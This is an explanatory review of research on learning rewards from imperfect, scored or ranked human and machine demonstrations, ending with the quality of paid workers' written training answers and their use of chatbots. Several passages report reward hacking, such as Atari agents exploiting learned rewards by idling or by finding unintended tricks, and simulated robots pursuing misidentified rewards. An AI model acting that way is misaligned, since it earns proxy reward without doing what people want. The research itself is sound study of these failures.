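The exact learner did best whenever the demonstrator's errors were systematic but not random, even though its assumption was false. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can often do well enough in these grids if it sees which square the demonstrator ends up on. Random errors made the false assumption much riskier. The exact learner earned less than 9 percent of the possible reward with two of the six types of demonstrator that made random errors, and about 48 percent with two more. It still earned 83 percent with the type that looked only a few steps ahead and 92 percent with a type that underestimated its chances. In that last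 case, it did about as well as the version that learned from known rewards.

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a neural network to predict the reward directly from behavior, without a model of the demonstrator. The training data are many examples of behavior paired with the reward that the person was pursuing. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this method does as well as the behavior allows. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it matched or beat the version with known rewards for every type of demonstrator.

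The approach can also learn from behavior that does not attempt the task. In a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, the demonstrator only reached toward the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

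This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labeled with their rewards. In a harder test, where the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced performance from 78 percent to 2 percent. When the labels did not cover every place the robot might go, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot headed for. The network's predictions could also become wrong if people's behavior changed after training, for example because of a new joystick or a month of practice.

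Choosing a specific theory of human error reduces the data needed. Reddy and colleagues' model of Lunar Lander players had only a few quantities to estimate, so five attempts at each of nine landing sites were enough. But the theory has to be close to the truth. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, other researchers have shown that when actions vary continuously, as a robot arm's do, tiny errors in the model of human behavior can cause huge errors in the inferred reward.

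All of the methods that learn from known rewards have the same weakness. Researchers know the goal they assigned but not everything the person wanted. Someone told to land between the flags may also want to save effort, and a learner that treats landing there as the whole reward will mistake the effort-saving for a false belief or a planning error. Shah and colleagues and *Supervised Reward Inference* avoided this problem by simulating their demonstrators. No real person could give 7,000 complete demonstrations, so a practical system would probably have to combine data from many people, whose skills and mistakes differ.

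## How can ranked, flawed demonstrations teach a machine to do better than the demonstrator?

If someone can tell a learner how good a demonstration was, the learner doesn't have to work out why it went wrong. That person doesn't need to have given the demonstration or know how the machine's controls work.

### From demonstrator to judge

In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) studied Distance Minimization Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a method in which an expert scores runs as a judge scores a gymnast. The method assumes that a run's score is roughly the total reward it earned and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The learner adds up the features over each run, then uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the scores.

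Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal. A method that learns from scored demonstrations can use even aimless behavior. Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite image into 1,350 squares and had a program wander across it at random. Another program scored each walk using hidden rewards, such as 10 points for a square of road and −10 for trees. Even when the researchers distorted each score by up to 100 percent, nine walks were enough to learn a policy almost 80 percent as good as the best one. The scores came from a program with artificial errors, so the result doesn't show how well human scores would work.

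There is also a proven limit on how much worse the learned behavior can be than the best behavior. If every score is within 1 point of the truth and the regression reproduces every score to within half a point, the limit is 3 points, twice the sum of the two errors. This holds only if, for each of the two behaviors, some mixture of the scored runs would have the same features. Otherwise the possible error grows, and it triples for a run with three times the features of a scored run.

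A mixture of runs can't earn a higher reward than the best run in it, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of features. So if a machine does better than every run the judge has scored, its behavior can't be a mixture of those runs.

### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Scores are only useful if the judge uses the scale consistently. A ranking is easier to give, because the judge only has to put the runs in order. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used rankings in a method called T-REX:

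1. Someone ranks a set of runs from worst to best. All of them can be poor.
2. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of a run. The learner adjusts the network until higher-ranked runs have higher totals.
3. A machine trains by reinforcement learning to earn as much of this reward as it can.

The method relies on *reward extrapolation*, which means that the learned reward also has to be accurate for behavior better than any of the ranked runs. In the second step, the learner minimizes this loss:

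L = − Σ log [ exp(r(ξ_better)) / (exp(r(ξ_worse)) + exp(r(ξ_better))) ]

The sum covers every pair of runs, and r(ξ) is the total reward of run ξ. The fraction is the Boltzmann formula for a comparison with β = 1, so the learner looks for the reward function that makes the judge's ranking most likely.

Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, which is not much data for training a neural network. T-REX therefore trains on thousands of pairs of short snippets and labels the snippet from the better run as the better one. These labels are sometimes wrong, but the benefit of the extra examples seems to outweigh the errors.

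Suppose a judge ranks three runs of a walking robot. In the worst, it covers 1 meter and falls after 10 seconds. In the next it covers 2 meters in 20 seconds, and in the best 3 meters in 30 seconds. A reward of 1 point per meter gives these runs totals of 1, 2 and 3, and so does a reward of 0.1 points per second upright. Both rewards fit the ranking equally well, with a loss of 0.75, compared with 2.08 for a reward that is zero everywhere. But a robot trained to cover distance will walk, while one trained to stay upright may just stand still.

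Now add a run in which the robot covers 2.5 meters before falling after 12 seconds, and suppose the judge ranks it above the run of 2 meters in 20 seconds. A reward for time alone can't explain this. If the reward is a points per meter and b points per second, the ranking requires

2.5a + 12b > 2a + 20b

which means that a must be more than 16 times b.

Some bad rewards still put all four runs in the right order. One gives 1 point per meter and 0.05 points per second. Walking 20 meters in 60 seconds earns 23 points, but standing still for 1,000 seconds earns 50, so a robot that maximizes this reward would not walk.

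### How far past the best run?

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 runs by a partly trained machine and ranked them by the true score, then hid the score from the learner. In another version, crowd workers watched pairs of videos and chose the one with better play. The accuracy column gives the share of pairs the workers ordered correctly.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, workers' ranking |
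|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

When trained on the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games and more than doubled its score on four. When trained on the workers' rankings, which were often wrong, it still beat the best demonstration on five. Each score comes from the best of three training attempts, so a typical attempt would do somewhat worse. On Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, T-REX did better than the machines that Ibarz and colleagues trained with expert play and thousands of comparisons of the machine's own behavior.

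The high scores do not always mean that the learner understood the game. In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor guide to the true score, and the learner beat the demonstrator by finding a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. Space Invaders is better evidence of extrapolation, because the learned reward was highest for a screen with every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration.

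Results on simulated robots were also mixed. A one-legged hopper trained on ranked demonstrations that covered at most 3.7 units learned to travel 15.1, while one trained on the true reward travelled only slightly farther, 15.9. But a four-legged robot trained on ranked demonstrations covered only 7.3 units, though its best demonstration covered 54.6.

In addition to these experiments with machine demonstrators, Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice human players on five games, again ranked by the true score. T-REX beat the best novice on three of them, scoring 6,869 against 875 on Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 on Space Invaders and 20,000 against 4,210 on Video Pinball. It failed on Ms. Pac-Man and scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600 points. Like Hero, both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals.

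The order in which demonstrations were made can sometimes supply the ranking. On the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues assumed that runs a machine made later in its training were better than earlier ones, and in most cases this worked about as well as using the true ranking. It might work with people too, since the people Sakr and colleagues studied improved from one day to the next. The assumption would fail for someone who gets tired during a long session.

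Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, applied T-REX to a robot that cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. The robot had to find the point where one piece of tissue was attached to another. It succeeded about 80 percent of the time in two simulated tasks. It did better than robots that copied expert demonstrations and came close to robots trained on the true reward, which succeeded 85 and nearly 90 percent of the time. On real cow muscle it succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two it stopped just short of the right point, which Karimi and colleagues traced to camera data that looked unlike the simulated tissue.

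The surgical study provides little evidence about human teachers, because a motion planner produced the flawed runs and a formula ranked them. Karimi and colleagues cite evidence that untrained people can rate surgical skill accurately from video, but they leave testing with human rankings to future work. One of their tasks also needed about 6,500 comparisons, which would be a lot for people to give.

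### Making a ranking with noise

Many collections of demonstrations have no ranking, and runs of similar quality are hard to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a way to produce a ranking without a judge, called D-REX:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copied policy with different amounts of noise. At 25 percent noise, for example, a quarter of its actions are random.
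3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a machine to maximize it.

Behavior that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, behavior that becomes less common is probably good, and behavior that is equally common at every level probably doesn't matter. This assumes that the copied policy is better than random actions and that more noise makes it worse. In nine simulated tasks, performance did fall almost steadily as the noise increased.

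D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. In Beam Rider it scored 7,220 against the best demonstration's 2,216, and in Breakout it scored 95 against 59. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. The demonstrators were again partly trained machines.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behavior alone cannot reveal what someone wants, and their argument applies to D-REX too. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance, which rules out the possibility that they want the opposite of what they do. But this assumption doesn't distinguish good habits from consistent bad ones. If a demonstrator always tilts the cup slightly to the left while carrying it, adding random actions will make that tilt less common, so the learned reward may favor it.

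Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator:

best possible reward − demonstrator's average reward > e + 2δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest error in the learned reward at any single moment, and e is the largest difference in any feature's total between the machine's final behavior and the best behavior. As before, γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99, the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, and the machine's behavior has the same feature totals as the best behavior, so e is 0. The right-hand side is then 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, so the machine will beat any demonstrator who falls more than 2 points short of the best.

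A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one if the learned reward is equally accurate in both cases. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can check it without knowing the true reward. It mainly shows that the learned reward's accuracy matters most.

Comparisons improve that accuracy quickly in theory. If each one rules out a random half of the remaining reward functions, seven comparisons eliminate more than 99 percent of the original set. The comparisons in D-REX are not random, so they may repeatedly rule out the same reward functions.

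### How much worse does noise make a run?

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, showed why this is a problem. Suppose three runs have no noise, some noise and full noise, and the total rewards of the cleanest and noisiest are fixed. The loss is lowest when the middle run's total is exactly halfway between them. This holds whether the middle run had 50 percent noise or 1 percent, although a run with 1 percent noise is probably almost as good as the cleanest.

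Chen and colleagues measured how noise affected trained machines on ten simulated tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve whose steepness and position varied from task to task. Such a curve explained 99.6 percent of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2 percent under D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, tries to recover this curve:

1. Learn a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations with an existing inverse reinforcement learning method.
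2. Run the policy with different amounts of noise, and score each run with the rough reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores, which smooths out many of the rough reward's errors.
4. Train a new reward so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at its noise level.

Chen and colleagues also added noise while learning the rough reward, because otherwise it would be unreliable for behavior worse than the demonstrations. On three simulated robots, their final reward had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the true one. They give an average of about 0.75 for D-REX, but this is generous to D-REX because it includes a hopper figure of 0.80 that D-REX reached with runs from one of their own data-generating methods. The table shows D-REX's results with its original copied policy and each method's results with the noise-trained policy.

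| Simulated robot | D-REX, copied policy | D-REX, noise-trained policy | SSRR, noise-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| One-legged hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain on the hopper came from learning from better runs. On the four-legged robot, neither change alone was enough, since fitting the curve to runs of the copied policy gave only 0.65. Machines trained on the SSRR rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much true reward as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX.

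Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to hit a table tennis ball with topspin, using five weak strikes they demonstrated by guiding the arm. The robot returned the ball 32 percent faster than they had, and with more spin. These figures cover only successful returns, which the robot made 75 percent of the time.

### Keeping many possible rewards

T-REX learns one reward function, though many others would fit the ranking. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which collects a large sample of reward functions instead. The better a function fits the ranking, the more often it appears in the sample. Testing a candidate only requires adding up rewards over the ranked runs, so a laptop can draw 100,000 of them in about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods have to train a machine for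 each candidate, which takes more than ten hours for an Atari game.

The sample gives a range of predictions for any new behavior. The average estimates how good the behavior is, and the 5th percentile gives a pessimistic estimate. Brown and colleagues used these estimates to look for *reward hacking*, in which a machine earns a high learned reward without doing what people want.

In Beam Rider, a player who never touches the controls can survive until the emulator shuts down. Doing nothing earned a true score of zero, but its average predicted score was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 predicted for a machine that played well. The 5th percentile of its predictions was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the good player, so the predictions for doing nothing varied widely across the sampled rewards.

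In Breakout, the warning was misleading. The table compares a player that never releases the ball with a machine trained on the most probable reward, before and after a person ranked one run from each.

| Behavior | True score | Average and 5th percentile before | Average and 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41 and 1 | −5 and −14 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98 and −370 | 607 and 289 |

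At first the excellent player looked far riskier than the one that did nothing. The best of the ranked runs had scored only 32, so the ranking didn't show whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. A cautious learner would have rejected the best behavior it had found. Two more ranked runs corrected both predictions.

The same remedy works for the walking robot. If the judge also ranks standing still for 100 seconds below the first run, the reward per meter must be more than 90 times the reward per second. Walking 20 meters in a minute then earns more than standing still for 1,000 seconds.

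### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When several people give demonstrations, the learner has to decide how much to trust each of them. *Expertise estimation* assumes that everyone wants the same thing but gives each person their own rationality coefficient β. Suppose an expert has a β of 5 and a novice has a β of 0.5. When one option is a point better than another, the expert picks it 99 percent of the time and the novice 62 percent. One choice by the expert then counts as much as ten by the novice.

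*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods of this kind tend to assign high reward to whatever people do most often. Suppose an expert picks the better of two options 99 percent of the time, and ten novices always pick the worse one. Together the novices outweigh the expert, so the learner rates the worse option higher. With 21 novices, the gap is at least half the largest that the model allows.

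Kim and colleagues proved that this can happen no matter how close to perfect the expert is. Their proof covers learners that fix each person's β in advance. A learner that estimates β from the choices might avoid the mistake, or it might misclassify the novices as the experts because they agree with each other.

Their alternative is to find the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function that is consistent with what the learner knows about the demonstrators. Someone first states a limit ε for each demonstrator, which is the most that their behavior could fall short of the best. The learner then keeps only the reward functions r for which

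(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator's total under r) ≤ ε

holds for every demonstrator at once. If the expert's limit is 0.01, no reward that puts the worse option clearly ahead can remain, however many novices chose it. The novices' limit is so loose that their choices rule out nothing.

This approach can also combine different people's skills. Suppose a trip has two legs, each with a main road and a shortcut that saves ten minutes. One driver knows only the shortcut on the first leg, and another knows only the one on the second. Each shortcut appears in half the demonstrations, so a learner that treats both drivers as equally reliable Boltzmann choosers will estimate that the shortcuts save no time.

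If the learner instead knows that each driver is at most ten minutes slower than the best possible trip, no shortcut can save more than ten minutes. That bound still allows rewards under which the shortcuts are useless or even slower, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of some behavior known to be worse, such as taking the main road on both legs. Under that reward, each shortcut saves ten minutes, so the machine should take both, which neither driver did.

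They proved that adding a demonstrator never makes the set larger, and gave two conditions under which the set is nearly right:

- **Someone is close to the best.** If a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and their limits are small, then any reward left in the set will also rate the best policy highly. For example, if the behavior differs by 0.1 and the average limit is 0.05, the best policy falls at most 0.15 short.
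- **The demonstrators cover enough ground.** Nobody has to be close to the best, but every seriously wrong reward must conflict with at least one demonstrator's behavior. That demonstrator's limit must also be close to their actual shortfall.

Rankings have a similar weakness to expertise estimation. In Kim and colleagues' example, only the first of three options is worth anything. One demonstrator always picks it, two nearly always pick the second, and a fourth always picks the third. A judge ranks each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. A T-REX learner with a fixed amount of reward to distribute then gives all of it to the second option, because that best explains two of the three comparisons.

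The example depends on the judge never comparing the good demonstrator with the two middling ones. If the learner also had those comparisons, the same formula would give all the reward to the first option. A complete ranking would have avoided this error, but a learner with only some of the pairs could easily make it.

Kim and colleagues tested their method in simulations where each demonstrator knew one of 20 shortcuts. With 20 demonstrators, the best route under the reward their method chose fell only 0.04 short, compared with 0.39 with one demonstrator. With a Boltzmann learner, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55. They also trained a small language model to evaluate sequences of calculator commands, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use one command. The model rated the right sequence above a nearly right one in 75 percent of cases, while a Boltzmann learner averaged 32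 percent, worse than guessing.

Someone still has to supply the limits. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, and the learner gets no information from one that is too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. Stating how far a person is from perfect is probably harder than saying which of two runs is better.

### When the reward fits for the wrong reason

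A learned reward can predict a judge's comparisons almost perfectly and still produce a machine that performs badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 error-free comparisons each. On new pairs of runs like those in training, the rewards scored the better run higher 93 to 98 percent of the time. Yet robots trained on these rewards reached a target in 10 percent of attempts, fed a patient in 60 percent and scratched an itch in 1 percent. Robots trained on the true reward succeeded in 83, 99 and 97 percent of attempts.

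The learned rewards rated the failed behavior above the successful behavior, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the gap. In the feeding task, nearly every run brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front, so the spoon's front-to-back position predicted the ranking about as well as its distance from the mouth did. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, and the robot therefore tried to bring the spoon behind the patient's head.

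*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*. A similar confusion arises in the video game CoinRun even when the machine trains on the true reward. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so a machine can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

Testing a reward on more runs of the same kind won't reveal the problem, since the misleading feature predicts the ranking there too. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues found that the robot did better as they removed more of the irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, from the reward's input. But they knew which features were irrelevant because they had written the true reward. The problem got worse when the comparisons contained errors or when the learner couldn't see relevant features.

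A ranking also can't show when going further in the preferred direction stops helping. Suppose three people carry a cup of coffee across a table in 60, 50 and 40 seconds without spilling, and a judge prefers the faster runs. The learned reward will rise with speed, so the robot may move the cup across in two seconds and spill the coffee. No ranking of the original runs could prevent this, because none of them was fast enough to cause a spill.

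The remedy, as with Ibarz and colleagues' Atari machines, is for someone to keep judging the new behavior during training. Tien and colleagues also recommend this, but it loses one of T-REX's main attractions, which is that nobody has to watch the machine once training starts.

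## Why are written demonstrations from paid workers often poor?

Paid workers can write worse answers than they would approve, even though writing requires little of the physical skill needed to teach a robot. Many earn a fixed sum per answer and write about subjects they don't know well, and they can now have a chatbot do the work.

### How written answers train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, which doesn't make it good at following instructions. Developers therefore collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers too, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. The answers are demonstrations, and the training is a form of imitation learning. It minimizes

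L = − Σ log π(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the answer someone wrote for it, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer.

The loss is lowest when the model shows the writers' habits, good and bad, as often as the writers do. Suppose 30 percent of writers begin with an empty stock phrase. If the model does so with probability q, its average loss on this choice is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3. More answers from the same writers would only bring the model closer to 30 percent.

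The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, two companies that supply freelance workers. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
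2. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first step trained by reinforcement learning to earn a higher predicted reward.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 percent of the time over those of the largest model trained on demonstrations alone. The third training step also gave InstructGPT more training on more prompts, so this doesn't prove that the demonstrations were bad. But it fits the pattern from robots and games, where machines learned to perform better from judgments than from imitation.

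Ouyang and colleagues' contractors worked under better conditions than many paid writers. They had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions and a chat room where they could ask questions. Even so, they were often answering a stranger's prompt and had to guess what that person wanted. A hired writer may never find out whether an answer was what the user had in mind, which the user can tell by reading it.

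### What the pay rewards

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize medical abstracts for $1 each. They expected each summary to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who uses a chatbot and finishes in one minute earns $60 an hour. If the only penalty is losing the dollar, reviewers would have to reject more than three quarters of the chatbot summaries for honest work to pay better.

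Actual rejection rates are far below that. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched people's ChatGPT logs with their work on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for research. Researchers there approved 99.6 percent of the submissions that involved ChatGPT and 99.7 percent of the others. They paid for all 60 submissions that involved ChatGPT even though the instructions clearly banned AI.

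At a fixed rate per answer, workers who write every word themselves earn more per hour by keeping their answers short and general. A careful answer also requires knowledge that the worker may not have. Someone who doesn't understand a medical abstract can still summarize it by rearranging its sentences. Workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues analyzed, and many reused long passages of the original.

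Checking doesn't easily fix poor demonstrations, because a reviewer needs to know the subject and read the source as well as the answer. A reviewer with a few minutes can see whether a summary is fluent and long enough, so writers have most reason to focus on those qualities.

### Who still writes training answers?

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe training answers that come largely from other language models. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) calls the open models that supply its answers "annotators". *Grove MoE* (2025) describes using language models to substantially expand a starting set of one to two million examples from human annotators and open-source material, and cites the scarcity and cost of human data.

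Other developers use published datasets. The training answers for *Motif 3* (2026) come mainly from Nemotron, a family of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. At least two Nemotron datasets are synthetic, according to *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Demonstrations can also come from the model being trained. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), developers kept successful runs from the model's early reinforcement learning and trained on those.

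Some smaller developers still pay for human writing where style matters. The training data for *Echo-N1* (2025), an AI companion, included conversations by human writers because the synthetic ones lacked nuance. Editors then had to fix logical inconsistencies in the synthetic conversations, and typing errors, verbal tics and misordered turns in the human ones.

What is known about this work at the largest companies comes mostly from journalists. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a writer it calls Katya, who blames ChatGPT for the loss of her marketing job. She joined Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions users might ask, ideal answers to them, and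 detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, and each task took hours.

The lists of criteria may now matter as much as the answers. A computer can test whether a program runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write criteria for good work. Developers can apply these criteria, which are a form of judgment, to any number of new answers, whereas an ideal answer demonstrates one response to one question.

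The other people who do this work include laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Many of them are probably far better qualified than the workers who summarized abstracts for a dollar. But the jobs can be insecure, and their purpose can be unclear. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or why, and the company canceled the project within days of her starting. Writers who don't know what an answer is for have to guess what would make it ideal, and they have little reason to improve if the job may end next week.

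### How many workers use a chatbot?

Veselovsky and colleagues ran their summary task around June 1, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. They chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Their 44 workers wrote 48 summaries of about 100 words each, and 46 remained after they removed duplicates.

"Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence" (Veselovsky et al., 2023) used a classifier to estimate how many of 46 summaries submitted by paid workers were written with ChatGPT. The classifier was trained on human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 summaries generated with ChatGPT, and it was about 99 percent accurate on test summaries of the same kind. It rated 21 of the workers' summaries (46 percent) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33 percent) as synthetic with at least 98 percent confidence. With so few summaries, the margins of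 error around these two estimates span 20 to 61 percent.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier never saw. Workers had typed five of the 46 summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Chance could explain that result, since a classifier that labeled 15 of the 46 as synthetic at random would also label all five as human about 12 percent of the time. The 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original are better evidence. The classifier labeled ten of them as synthetic, so workers had probably pasted those from a chatbot.

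Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model for the same task. They then divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the instructions and web page. The table shows the estimated share of synthetic summaries for each version.

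| What workers were asked | Ordinary text | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| To use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut the estimate by almost half. Asking people afterwards was a poor way to find out, because only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strictest checks admitted it.

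More recent estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and looked for people who copied the questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 percent of workers on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk, although both groups were paid the same. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

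Sehgal and colleagues found a much lower rate. They had the logs of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 712,930 submissions by those people between December 2022 and February 2026. Only 1 percent of the submissions involved an answer from ChatGPT, with no detectable rise over time. Yet 68 percent of the people had made at least one such submission, and the most frequent 5 percent accounted for 64 percent of the cases.

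These figures measure different things, which explains much of the gap. A person who uses a chatbot once in 500 jobs counts toward the 68 percent but hardly affects the 1 percent. Also, most jobs on Prolific aren't writing tasks like the summaries. The 1 percent may be too low, since three quarters of the 408 people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. For someone who collects written training answers, the summary studies are probably the closer match, although they are small and more than three years old.

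In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowds for free text. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. This is the share of researchers who noticed it at least once, not the share of answers, and people who worry about the issue were probably more likely to respond. Nearly two thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took longer, a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people may use a chatbot to avoid thinking, even when it saves no time.

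People who are paid specifically to train AI also use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who said that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed people for it. One contractor described it as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Mercor says it removes anyone it catches. Nobody has published a count, so these accounts show that vetted and monitored workers do this, but not how often.

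### What a pasted answer records

By some measures the pasted text was better. In Veselovsky and colleagues' follow-up, the summaries that the classifier labeled as synthetic kept 40 percent of the abstract's essential keywords, while the human ones kept 31 percent. Synthetic summaries of the same abstract were also much more alike, scoring 46 percent on a measure of shared wording, compared with 27 percent for human ones.

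When a worker pastes in a chatbot's answer, a learner that treats it as a demonstration will draw the wrong conclusions about the worker. The standard model assumes that the worker chose the answer from everything they could have written. In fact they chose between pasting a ready-made answer and spending several minutes writing one, so the text shows only that they expected it to be accepted. Its wording, facts and order of points come from the chatbot.

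When workers use AI to write their answers, the answers can fail to reflect what the workers want. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30 percent of the people who seemed to write their own answers wanted drone operators to delete their data, but only 11 percent of the suspected AI answers mentioned deletion. The suspected AI answers typically covered four themes instead of one, but they were similar to each other in content and wording. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants.

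The data also doesn't record how skilled each worker was. *REALM* (2026) estimates workers' expertise for fine-tuning, but workers who paste from the same chatbot will agree with each other, so a method like this may mistake them for experts.

A developer who only wants good answers might accept ones written by a model, especially since annotators often rate these above human ones, but paying people to paste them in is a waste. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-annotated training example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for training a helpful assistant.

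Researchers fine-tuned three open models on either human or synthetic data, and at equal cost the human data never did better. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only when the researchers spent $13,000 on it. On summarization, it didn't match synthetic data at any budget they compared. One popular human dataset was also much worse than another, even after standard cleaning.

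These results may favor synthetic data somewhat, because a language model decided which answers were better. But on a sample of 50 comparisons per task, the model agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other. The $1.30 figure is an estimate from a single earlier project. All the human data in the experiment may also be less useful than what an expert would write in several hours.

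Expert answers are valuable when they contain something that existing models don't know or often get wrong. An answer pasted from a model does the most damage on those questions, because the developer pays an expert's rate for the mistake the expert was supposed to correct.

### Workers can outsource judgments too

Choosing between two answers takes less work than writing one, which reduces the temptation to cheat but doesn't remove it. Among the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found AI help, 53 percent involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer. Unlike a pasted paragraph, which has a recognizable style, a click looks the same whether the worker or an AI chose the answer. Prolific's own detector checks only open-ended questions.

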